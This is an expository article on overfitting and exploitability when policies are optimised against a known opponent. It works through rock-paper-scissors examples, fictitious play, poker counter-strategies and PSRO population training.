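# Overfitting and exploitability when agents optimize policies against a disclosed opponent

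## Best responses, cycles and how exploitability is measured

In game theory and machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives a player's move, or a probability for each move, in every situation the player can meet. It can be a table of probabilities, a neural network or a computer program. Textbook game theory mostly assumes that players choose their policies without seeing one another's. That assumption may not hold for software, because anyone with a copy of a program can read it or run it many times, then compute a response tuned to it.

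A policy tuned to beat one known opponent often beats that opponent but loses to others, which is called overfitting to an opponent. Someone else can also study the tuned policy and build a counter to it, and it may lose far more to that counter than the policy it defeated ever lost. A policy's exploitability is, roughly, the amount that a perfectly informed opponent can win from it. Researchers have run into both problems in poker, Go and StarCraft, and more recently with language models that write game-playing programs. Most of the concepts used to describe these problems date from around 1950, and nearly all of them can be explained with rock-paper-scissors.

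### What it means to know the opponent

An opponent counts as disclosed if the optimizer can read its policy as code, run a fixed copy of it, or reconstruct it from records of play. These kinds of access differ considerably in what they reveal about the policy.

An opponent's source code contains its whole policy, including its replies to moves nobody has tried yet. If the program randomizes, a reader learns the probabilities but not the next draw. Even with the code, computing a best response may be infeasible in a large game.

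A fixed copy of the opponent may be unreadable, as large neural networks generally are, but the optimizer can play against it as often as its budget allows. This is useful because a multiplayer game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem once the other players stop changing, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm (a method that improves a policy by trial and reward) can then search for the best response.

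A record of past play is the weakest of the three. It covers only the situations that came up, so the optimizer has to guess how the opponent would answer a move nobody made against it. It is also only a sample, and if it is short, the opponent's habits are hard to distinguish from luck.

### Best responses and the value of a game

In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs add up to zero, so whatever one wins the other loses. All other games are general-sum, including those in which the players partly or wholly share an interest. Player i's expected payoff is uᵢ(π₁, π₂) when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. A best response to π₂ is a policy π₁ that maximizes u₁(π₁, π₂). A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) introduced this concept for players who act independently.

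Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and an opponent who plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Always playing rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 per round. Always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and that is the best response, because a mixture of moves only earns the weighted average of these three numbers. (An optimizer who had to estimate the 0.3 from a record of 100 rounds would have a standard error of about 0.08.)

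Now let the opponent see this reply and answer it, and let the two sides go on in turn:

- A plays paper and earns 0.3 against B's original mixture.
- B switches to scissors and earns 1.
- A switches to rock and earns 1.
- B switches to paper and earns 1.
- A switches to scissors and earns 1.
- B switches to rock and earns 1.
- A switches to paper and earns 1, and the sequence starts again from B's scissors.

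After the opening move, every reply earns the game's maximum payoff. But B's original mixture lost 0.3 per round to the best possible reply, while every later policy in the list loses 1. Optimizing against a known opponent made both sides easier to beat, and their results in each match didn't show it.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can avoid being exploited by playing each move with probability one third, which earns exactly 0 on average against any opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives a similar guarantee for every finite two-player zero-sum game. There is a number v, the value of the game (0 in rock-paper-scissors), such that player 1 has a policy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and player 2 has a policy that holds player 1 to at most v on average. The guarantee holds even if the opponent has read the policy, so a player at equilibrium in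 a zero-sum game loses nothing by publishing its probabilities.

### Exploitability and NashConv

For player 1 in a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy is the distance between the value and the worst case:

exploitability(π₁) = v − min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π₁ is an equilibrium policy. The 0.5/0.3/0.2 mixture has exploitability 0.3, always-paper has 1, and the uniform mixture has 0.

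NashConv measures a whole set of policies at once. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

Here π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of every player except i. Suppose A always plays paper against B's mixture of 0.5 rock, 0.3 paper and 0.2 scissors. A is already best-responding, so it can gain nothing by switching. B earns −0.3 and could earn 1 by playing scissors, a gain of 1.3. NashConv is the sum of these gains, 1.3. It also equals the sum of the two policies' exploitabilities, 1 for A and 0.3 for B, as it always does in two-player zero-sum games. Mathematicians often call NashConv in these games the duality gap.

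Published exploitability figures may not be comparable, because papers define the exploitability of a pair of policies differently. Lanctot and colleagues treat it as another name for NashConv, which is 1.3 here. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games research, divides NashConv by the number of players, which gives 0.65. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes the larger of the two individual exploitabilities, which is 1.

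NashConv also applies to general-sum games, where it is still zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The exploitability of a single policy is less suited to these games, because they have no single value to measure from and the opponent who does the most damage may also hurt itself. Making a policy visible also has a different effect in general-sum games, since it can change which equilibrium the players reach. If one player commits first to a policy that the other will see, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Programs that read each other's source code can reach a program equilibrium.

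### Fictitious play

The turn-by-turn replies above went in circles because each side answered only the latest policy. George W. Brown proposed answering the whole history instead, first in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), and then in a paper of 1951 that gave the method its name, fictitious play. It works like this:

1. Each player makes an arbitrary first move.
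2. Each player counts the opponent's moves so far and treats their frequencies as if they were the opponent's policy.
3. Each player makes the move that is the best response to those frequencies.
4. Both add the new moves to the counts and return to step 2.

Fictitious play outputs the average, meaning the frequencies of all moves so far. The latest move is only a step in the calculation. In Brown's version the players update alternately, but Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, found that nearly all later work has them update at the same time.

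In rock-paper-scissors, play still cycles through the moves. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence when both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, nine papers and so on. Wang's formulas give the following figures at the ends of three runs of scissors.

| Rounds played | Rock, paper and scissors so far | Length of the last run | Exploitability of the average |
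| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280, 300, 320 | 59 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800, 30,000, 30,200 | 599 | 0.0022 |

Each run is only two rounds longer than the one before, so a single run makes up a shrinking share of the history. The average approaches one third for each move. A player who repeated the current move would have exploitability 1 at every stage.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works in every finite two-player zero-sum game. At any time, the two players' histories give bounds on the value v. The best fixed move against player 2's record would have earned player 1 at least v per round, and the best fixed move against player 1's record would have held player 1 to at most v. Robinson showed by induction on the size of the game that both bounds converge to v. If some move is never a best response during a long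 stretch of play, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds. If every move becomes a best response at some point in the stretch, the running scores of the moves cannot be far apart at the end, because no score changes by more than the largest payoff in a round. In both cases, the gap between the bounds in total payoff grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

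The rate at which the average converges remained an open question for much longer. In 1958, Shapiro used Robinson's argument to show that, with m moves for one player and n for the other, the gap after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^(1/(m+n−2)), up to a constant. This bound is very weak. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is 1/√t, the rate the table shows for rock-paper-scissors. Daskalakis and Pan refuted one form of this conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their construction let an adversary choose among tied best responses. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), by Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, showed that a fixed tie-breaking rule restores the 1/√t rate for the kind of game Daskalakis and Pan had used, which left some hope for the conjecture.

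Wang's counterexample is a game with ten moves per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks only as 1/t^(1/3). In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) have since given a computer-checked proof that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 moves per player and a rate of 1/t^(1/k). Cutting the gap tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds in rock-paper-scissors, but a hundred million times as many in their game with 76 moves per player, where k is 8. Nobody yet has a general description of the games in which Karlin's rate does hold, so Robinson's theorem is little help in predicting how good the average will be after any practical number of rounds.

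### Shapley's game

Outside zero-sum games, the average in fictitious play may never settle. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gives an example in which each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns 1 if both choose the same number. Player 2 earns 1 if the pair, with player 1's number first, is (1, 3), (2, 1) or (3, 2). All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability one third.

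At (1, 1), player 1 has no reason to switch, but player 2 eventually moves to 3. Player 1 then eventually moves to 3 too, while player 2 stays. Play continues from (3, 3) through (3, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 1) back to (1, 1), and the cycle repeats indefinitely. This resembles rock-paper-scissors, but the runs grow differently. Shapley showed that each run tends to be about 1.466 times as long as the one before, so each visit to (1, 1) lasts almost ten times as long as the previous one. A run that is just ending therefore always accounts for roughly a third of all play so far. That is enough to keep shifting the averages, which circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

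In every round of the cycle one of the players earns 1, so their combined payoff averages 1 per round, compared with two thirds at the equilibrium. When a game is not zero-sum, failing to converge therefore does not necessarily mean playing badly.

### Cycles and overfitting are different things

It is easy to run together a cycle in a game, a cycle in learning, and a policy's overfitting to its opponent.

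Rock-paper-scissors has a cycle in its payoffs: paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. This cycle exists whether or not the players are learning, and it remains after both have found the equilibrium. Some games have no such cycles. Berger considers games in which no sequence of profitable switches, by one player at a time, returns to its starting point. He proved that in these games, excluding those with tied payoffs, Brown's alternating version of fictitious play always settles into each player repeating a single move.

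Whether policies cycle during learning depends on the learning procedure as well as the game. In rock-paper-scissors, repeatedly best-responding to the latest policy cycles forever and makes no progress. Fictitious play also cycles, but its average policies converge. Linear programming solves the same game without cycling.

A policy overfits when it does well against the opponents used in optimization but poorly against others. This can happen after a single best response, even in a game without cycles. In a game where two drivers each earn 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, a learner trained with a partner who keeps left will also keep left. Neither driver can then gain by deviating, so NashConv is 0 and learning stops immediately. But the learner earns 0 with a partner who keeps right. In games with common interests, a NashConv of 0 therefore doesn't rule out complete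 failure with a new partner.

### Why winning every test match proves little

Exploitability is a policy's worst-case loss over all possible opponents, and a test covers only some of them. The largest loss in a test is therefore only a lower bound on exploitability, unless the test includes a best response. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats, on average, every opponent that plays rock more often than scissors. An evaluator could test that policy against a thousand such opponents, with half of them held out of optimization, and record a thousand wins, even though its exploitability is 1 because always playing scissors beats it every time.

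In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature poker with six cards. The agent lost 0.72 per game against a policy very close to equilibrium. Its NashConv was 4.78, or an average of 2.39 per seat, so a best response would have won more than three times as much. Random play has a NashConv of 4.74, which means the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than random play, although its head-to-head loss might have suggested only a moderate weakness. The match also shows a limit of equilibrium play, which is safe but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy of choosing uniformly at random only ties on average with a player who always chooses rock.

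Their Go experiment is a more familiar case, in which a strong program has an unnoticed weakness. An AlphaZero-style agent, which learns by playing itself, won all its games against two established Go programs. A second agent, trained only to beat the first, learned to do so regardless of how much search the first was allowed. The exploit depended on how the software scored stones that human players would have removed as dead, and the first agent would have won under human conventions. I would not read its losses as evidence that it played Go poorly, but they were real losses under the rules used in the experiment.

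Computing an exact best response is infeasible in games as large as heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around 10^160 decision points, because the calculation has to visit every one. A trained exploiter gives a lower bound instead, but the bound can be loose, so a failed search for weaknesses partly reflects the exploiter used. Timbers and colleagues tested their exploiter on simple hold'em policies whose NashConv they could work out by hand. It found 99 per cent of the true figure against a player who chooses moves at random, but only 69 per cent against one who always calls. An older, poker-specific method found 65 per cent and 99 per cent respectively.

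Even an exact exploitability figure can fail to separate strong policies from weak ones. In chess, a strong program that loses to one obscure line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also recording how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win. In their Go experiments, the exploiter needed significantly more training as they gave the victim more search, but it always started winning eventually.

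## Poker: counter-strategies built for one known opponent

Poker researchers call a policy tuned to one opponent a counter-strategy, and they have measured how much such policies win from that opponent and how much they can lose to others. Much of the early work used heads-up limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards, share five public cards and bet in fixed amounts. The usual unit is the mb/h, a thousandth of a small bet won per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mb/h, and a strong professional hopes to win about 50.

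The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, too many for researchers to compute an exact best response in 2007. They therefore worked in an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical.

### Frequentist best response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built their counter-strategies from records of play. They typically had the opponent play five million hands against a program that calls and raises at random, because this draws the opponent into a wide range of situations. They then counted how often the opponent took each action at each decision point in the abstraction. These frequencies form a model of the opponent, which defaults to calling where they had no observations. The frequentist best response is the exact best response to this model within the abstraction.

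Researchers built a counter-strategy for each of seven poker programs. Each counter-strategy beat the program it was built for, by between 33 and 2,170 mb/h. Each then played the other six programs and a near-equilibrium policy, and together the counter-strategies lost 42 of these 49 matches.

A program called A60, a failed experiment, is so weak that the frequentist best response built for it wins 2,170 mb/h. The near-equilibrium policy also beats A60, by 93 mb/h. But all six responses built for other programs lost to A60, one of them by 557 mb/h.

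Even small differences between opponents reduced a response's winnings. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, used the same solving method and abstraction, and differed only in how long the solver had run. The response built for S1239 won 106 mb/h against S1239, while the response built for S1399 won 75 mb/h against it, about 30 per cent less.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues wanted a counter-strategy that would still hold up if the opponent departed from the model. Their method, the restricted Nash response, works as follows:

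1. Choose a probability p.
2. Add a hidden random draw to the start of each hand. With probability p, the opponent has to follow the modelled policy for that hand. Otherwise it can play however it likes.
3. Solve this modified game for an equilibrium, and keep the policy of the player who faces the restricted opponent.
4. Repeat with other values of p.

Setting p to 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium policy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model.

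For example, in rock-paper-scissors, suppose the model is the earlier opponent, who plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. If p is below two thirds, the opponent can use its free rounds to play each move one third of the time overall, so the restricted Nash response is the uniform mixture, which wins nothing on average. If p is between two thirds and five sixths, the response plays rock one third of the time and paper two thirds, which wins 0.167 per round from the modelled opponent and has exploitability 0.33. Above five sixths, the response is always paper, which wins 0.3 per round and has exploitability 1.

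The middle policy therefore keeps 56 per cent of the best response's winnings with a third of its exploitability. A simpler compromise is to play always-paper in a randomly chosen third of rounds and the uniform mixture in the rest. That has the same exploitability but wins only 0.1.

In fact, no policy with the same or lower exploitability can win more from the modelled opponent than a restricted Nash response does. To see why, let π₁ be the response, m the modelled policy, v the value of the original game and ε the exploitability of π₁. The opponent's free play does as much damage to π₁ as possible, so in the modified game π₁ earns

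p · u₁(π₁, m) + (1 − p)(v − ε)

Any other policy with exploitability of at most ε earns at least v − ε against the same free play. If it also won more from m, it would earn more than π₁ in the modified game, which is impossible because π₁ is a best response there.

For the hold'em tests, Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each opponent so that the response's exploitability within the abstraction was about 100 mb/h. The table gives winnings in mb/h, and each average covers all eight opponents, including the one the response was built for.

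| Opponent modelled | Near-equilibrium policy against it | Frequentist response against it | Restricted response against it | Frequentist response, average | Restricted response, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
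| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The restricted responses lost only 12 of their 49 matches against other opponents, and never by more than 45 mb/h. But the near-equilibrium policy averaged 56, about the same as most of them. A restricted response pays off when the model is roughly right, and otherwise does little harm. (The response to S1239 beat it by more than the frequentist best response did. This can happen because the frequentist response is only optimal against a model, within an abstraction.)

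The trade-off between gain and exploitability depends on the opponent. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed it exactly for Leduc, the six-card poker game. Against an opponent who calls far too often, the response with p = 0.5 kept 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability. Against an opponent close to equilibrium, responses with low exploitability gained almost nothing, and the best response was the most exploitable policy they plotted, at 3.01 chips per hand. When an opponent makes only tiny mistakes, many replies are almost equally good, and a best response always plays whichever is slightly better.

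Johanson and colleagues also tested their counter-strategies on held-out opponents. They gave an algorithm four counter-strategies and let it choose among them during 1,000-hand matches, based on results so far. With frequentist responses, the algorithm won more on average than the near-equilibrium policy did against the four programs it had prepared for, but only because it won so much from A80. It did poorly against two independently written competition programs. With restricted responses, it won more from both programs than the near-equilibrium policy did.

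### Data-biased responses

A restricted Nash response gives the same weight to every part of the opponent model, including parts based on very few observations. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed that this can cause it to overfit. Their opponent was an overly aggressive program based on Orange, a policy that had played human professionals in the first Man-Machine Poker Championship in 2007. They built a model of the program from a million hands of its play and computed responses for increasing values of p. As p rose, the responses won more from the model, but beyond a certain point they won less from the program itself.

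With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable. A million hands of self-play didn't help either, because the model simply called in situations that never came up in self-play.

Data-biased responses set the trust separately at each decision point. Where the restricted Nash response makes one draw per hand, the opponent now follows the model at decision point I with probability P(I), which depends on n, the number of times the researchers saw the opponent act there. One of their rules is

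P(I) = Pmax · n / (n + s)

With Pmax and s both at 1, a single observation gives a trust of 0.5, and 99 observations give 0.99. At decision points with no observations, the trust is 0, so the solver optimizes against the worst possible opponent and needs no default action. The rule also has a Bayesian justification. With Pmax at 1, it gives the best worst-case result over all prior beliefs about the opponent that carry no more weight than s observations at each decision point.

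Johanson and Bowling compared four rules for how much to trust the data. The rule that gave full trust after a single observation still overfitted, so gaps in the data were only part of the problem. Frequencies based on a few hands are also misleading. The other three rules, which required ten observations or increased trust gradually, did not overfit even with Pmax at 1. A gradual rule also handled self-play data. Given only 100 or 1,000 hands, it gained little, but it became only slightly more exploitable as long as Pmax stayed below 1.

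### Overfitting to a simplified game

A near-equilibrium program can overfit too, even though its designers didn't build it to beat a particular opponent. They solve an abstraction of the game that restricts both players, so the policy is tuned to an opponent who can't use every strategy the real game allows.

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) gives a small example in which refining an abstraction makes its solution more exploitable. The row player chooses A or B, and only two of the column player's four moves, c and d, matter. A earns the row player 8 against c and 0 against d, while B earns 5 against c and 6 against d. Playing B eight times in nine and A otherwise guarantees the value of the game, about 5.33. If the abstraction contains only B and c, its solution is B, which has an exploitability of just 0.33 in the full game. If the designer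 adds A, the solution changes to A, because A earns 8 against c and B earns only 5. But a real opponent can play d, so the exploitability rises to 5.33.

The same thing happened in Leduc with the kinds of abstractions poker programmers used. When neither player could tell a jack from a queen as a private card, the first player's solution was exploitable for 272 mb/h. When both could tell all three ranks apart, the figure rose to 360. In a no-limit version of Leduc, exploitability was 238 with only all-in bets, rose to 373 when pot-sized bets were added, and fell to 94 with two more bet sizes.

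Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's own abstraction cannot make that player more exploitable, provided the opponent is left unabstracted. In limit Leduc, they solved for a policy that ignored its private card until the public card appeared, against an unrestricted opponent. Its exploitability was 219. A policy with full use of its own cards, solved against an opponent with the three-rank abstraction, had an exploitability of 491. Restricting the opponent therefore increased exploitability more than hiding the player's own card did. However, leaving one side unabstracted usually makes a large game too big to solve.

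Waugh and colleagues expected such cases to be common in larger poker games too. Nobody could check until *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to compute exact best responses in limit hold'em. Visiting every state would take ten years at three billion states per second. Their method instead goes through the public events (the bets and shared cards) and handles all of a player's possible private hands at once. It also compares hands by rank, merges situations that differ only in suit, and splits the work into 24,570 independent pieces. The calculation takes 76 processor-days, or a little over a day on 72 processors.

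They applied it to seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, whose exploitability ranged from 135 to 422 mb/h. Match results had barely reflected these differences. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, beat one called Hyperborean by only about 3 mb/h, yet its exploitability was 300 mb/h and Hyperborean's was 135. PULPO, with an exploitability of 399 mb/h, won the event that rewarded total winnings. These figures measure losses to an opponent who knows the whole policy, and the researchers doubted that anyone without that knowledge could win even 135 mb/h.

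Larger abstractions consistently produced less exploitable policies with all four abstraction methods tested, a better result than the Leduc experiments had suggested. But a different kind of overfitting appeared as the solver ran. Exploitability within the abstraction kept falling, while exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly over billions of iterations.

Solving a slightly altered game could even make a policy less exploitable in the real one. The version of Orange that played in a 2008 match came from an abstraction that paid the winner 7 per cent extra. It was exploitable for 227 mb/h in the real game, compared with 235 for the equilibrium policy from an abstraction of the same size without the bonus. The researchers suggested that the bonus might mask some of the abstraction's errors, but had no firm explanation.

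### Local best response

Limit hold'em was essentially solved in 2015, with an 11-terabyte policy that took more than 900 processor-years to compute. No-limit hold'em allows bets of any size and is far too large for either that approach or the exact best-response calculation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) therefore introduced local best response, which finds a lower bound on exploitability with little computation.

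It requires access to the opponent's policy. After each of the opponent's actions, the method looks up how likely the policy was to take that action with each of the 1,326 possible private hands, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand. It then looks one action ahead, assuming that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand unless the opponent folds immediately. Suppose the pot is P, calling costs c, and the method is considering a raise of a on top. If the opponent folds with probability f, and the method would win a showdown against the remaining hands with probability w, the raise is worth

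f · P + (1 − f) · [w(P + a) − (1 − w)(c + a)]

The method takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero. Because it plays legal poker, its average winnings cannot exceed those of a true best response.

Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. Each was exploitable for more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, over four times what a player loses by always folding. In the competition itself, the margin in every match between the top three programs was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Most of the losses appeared even when the method used only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs' abstractions generally include, so the main cause was the way the programs grouped cards.

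However, a low result from local best response is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit. Against one program that did not group cards, the method lost 536 units per hand when restricted to the bet sizes the program was designed to handle, although a true best response with the same bets would have won 90. When the method could use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403.

### Exploiting an opponent safely

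All the counter-strategies so far accept some risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) argued in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking anything relative to the value of the game. As Milec and colleagues (2025) summarize the condition in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, the player must track what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and never risk more than that.

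This works like an account that starts at zero. Before each hand, the player chooses a policy whose exploitability is no greater than the balance. After the hand, the player adds its expected result, given how the opponent played, and subtracts the value of the game. The balance can never go below zero, so the player expects at least the value of the game over the whole match. Winnings from lucky cards don't count, since even a perfect opponent can be unlucky.

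The near-equilibrium policy's 93 mb/h against A60 adds up to 93 small bets over 1,000 hands. If that policy were an exact equilibrium, the player could then use a counter-strategy with an exploitability of 3,000 mb/h for 31 hands and still expect at least the value of the game, even if A60 suddenly became a perfect player.

This only works in repeated zero-sum games where the opponent makes mistakes that lose value even against safe play. In rock-paper-scissors, no mistake loses value against the uniform mixture, so the balance never rises and the player can never deviate. Poker has such mistakes, but the opponent's cards often stay hidden, and a cautious player then has to assume that a suspicious fold was correct. The player is also guaranteed only the value of the game. An opponent can make small mistakes as bait and later win the money back, whereas an equilibrium player would have kept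 the gains.

The player also needs to know the value of the game and the exploitability of its own policies. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that the successes of safe exploitation have come in small games, where equilibria are typically known in advance, and they extend the approach to approximate equilibria. In large games, even a player's normal policy is probably exploitable, so Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, require only that adapting to an opponent not make the player more exploitable than it already was.

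Li and Huang fix a limit on exploitability in advance, so the agent doesn't have to build up an allowance through play. The agent starts from equilibrium and records how often the opponent takes each action in different kinds of situation. Once a frequency clearly differs from its equilibrium level, the agent updates its opponent model with the smallest deviation consistent with the data and computes restricted responses. It then calculates the exact exploitability of each complete candidate strategy and plays only those within the limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't push the expected loss per hand past the limit.

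The agent played 800-hand Leduc matches against 24 opponents, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand. In the last fifth of each match, it gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand, compared with 1.169 for a best response to the opponent's true policy. Another agent chose at random before each hand between equilibrium play and a best response to the same kind of model. It gained slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04. One opponent pretended to be weak and then switched to a best response. The agent with the limit lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while the same system without the limit lost 1.25.

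The harder problem was gathering enough evidence. Detecting that an opponent takes an action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 requires about a thousand observations of that kind of situation, but 800 hands provide only a few dozen. Among 12 opponents who made small mistakes across many decisions, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. This fits Ganzfried's (2025) assessment in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in such games. Li and Huang's guarantee also depends on computing an exact best response, which takes three milliseconds in Leduc but is infeasible in no-limit hold'em.

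An opponent may also change partway through a match. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a budget for deviating from a fixed policy over a whole session. Before each deviation, the agent estimates how much it could lose now and how much the same budget might earn later. In Leduc tests where the best opportunities came late, this captured 78 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent for a version that did not estimate later gains. But the budget counts changes in move probabilities, which are only indirectly related to the money at risk, so the safety of the method rests on learned estimates and tests against chosen opponents.

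In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) train a neural network against a varied pool of weak opponents and give it access to earlier hands. The network exploits weak players inside and outside the pool, and does no worse than before against equilibrium opponents. Its results against weak players outside the pool are evidence that it has not simply overfitted to the pool. The equilibrium result is much less informative about its exploitability, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to punish mistakes.

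## Laser tag and StarCraft II: training against a population instead of one opponent

The counter-strategies in the poker experiments overfitted to fixed opponents. Two learners that train together can also overfit to each other, even though neither is fixed. Each trains with only one partner, so its policy may work only with agents that behave like that partner.

Lanctot and colleagues measured this by swapping partners. They trained a pair of agents by independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings, and repeated the experiment several times with nothing different but the random seed. They then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run, for 100 games per pairing, and entered the average total reward in a grid. Pairs that trained together lie on the diagonal of the grid, and strangers lie off it. If D̄ is the average on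 the diagonal and Ō the average off it, the proportional loss from playing with a stranger is

R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

Lanctot and colleagues call the effect joint policy correlation. Their games are set in small grid worlds where each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. The victim returns to a starting position but loses no points, so the game isn't zero-sum, and a lower combined score means the agents made fewer tags. In gathering, the agents collect apples. In pathfind, each agent earns a point once both have reached their destinations.

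| Game | Reward, trained together | Reward, strangers | Loss | Loss after population training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | none |

(The losses in the table follow from the average rewards. For the middle map Lanctot and colleagues print 62.5 and 8.2 per cent, which don't match their own averages.)

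The strangers had trained under identical conditions, yet on the largest map they earned little more than a quarter of what the original partners earned. The loss grew with map size, as the agents could see less of the map at once. There was almost no loss in the gathering and pathfind games, presumably because an agent can do well in them whatever its partner does. The test would also show no loss in a zero-sum game, because the total reward is zero for every pairing.

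### Policy-Space Response Oracles

To reduce this kind of overfitting, Lanctot and colleagues trained each new policy against a stored population of earlier ones. Their algorithm, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), works like this:

1. Give each player a population of one policy, which moves at random.
2. Play every policy in one population against every policy in the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
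3. Treat the table as a small game in which choosing a policy counts as a move. From it, compute a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability for each policy in that player's population.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning, drawing its opponent before each game from the other player's meta-strategy. The result is an approximate best response to that meta-strategy.
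5. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 2.

An "oracle" here is any procedure that supplies the best response. The final product is the meta-strategy, under which a player draws one stored policy at the start of a game and uses it throughout.

Step 3 doesn't specify how to compute the meta-strategy, and different choices produce several older algorithms. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, the turn-by-turn replying that cycled in rock-paper-scissors. Weighting all the policies equally gives fictitious play. Taking the weights from a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table gives double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003.

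Suppose both players start with rock, compute exact best responses and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. With double oracle, the first reply is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-move game is to always play paper, and the next reply is scissors. Once the game includes all three moves, the equilibrium plays each one third of the time, and no reply earns more than zero. If the meta-strategy instead gives every policy in the population equal weight, the first three replies are all paper, so play begins rock, paper, paper, paper, as in fictitious play. The table gives the exploitability of the meta-strategy under each rule.

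| Policies added | Newest policy only | Equal weights | Nash equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Double oracle shows no progress until it finishes. In a two-player zero-sum game, it can stop once neither player's best response improves on the equilibrium of the table, because the search for a best response covers all policies, including those not yet stored. In a finite game this always happens eventually, but the algorithm may first have to add every policy, as it did here.

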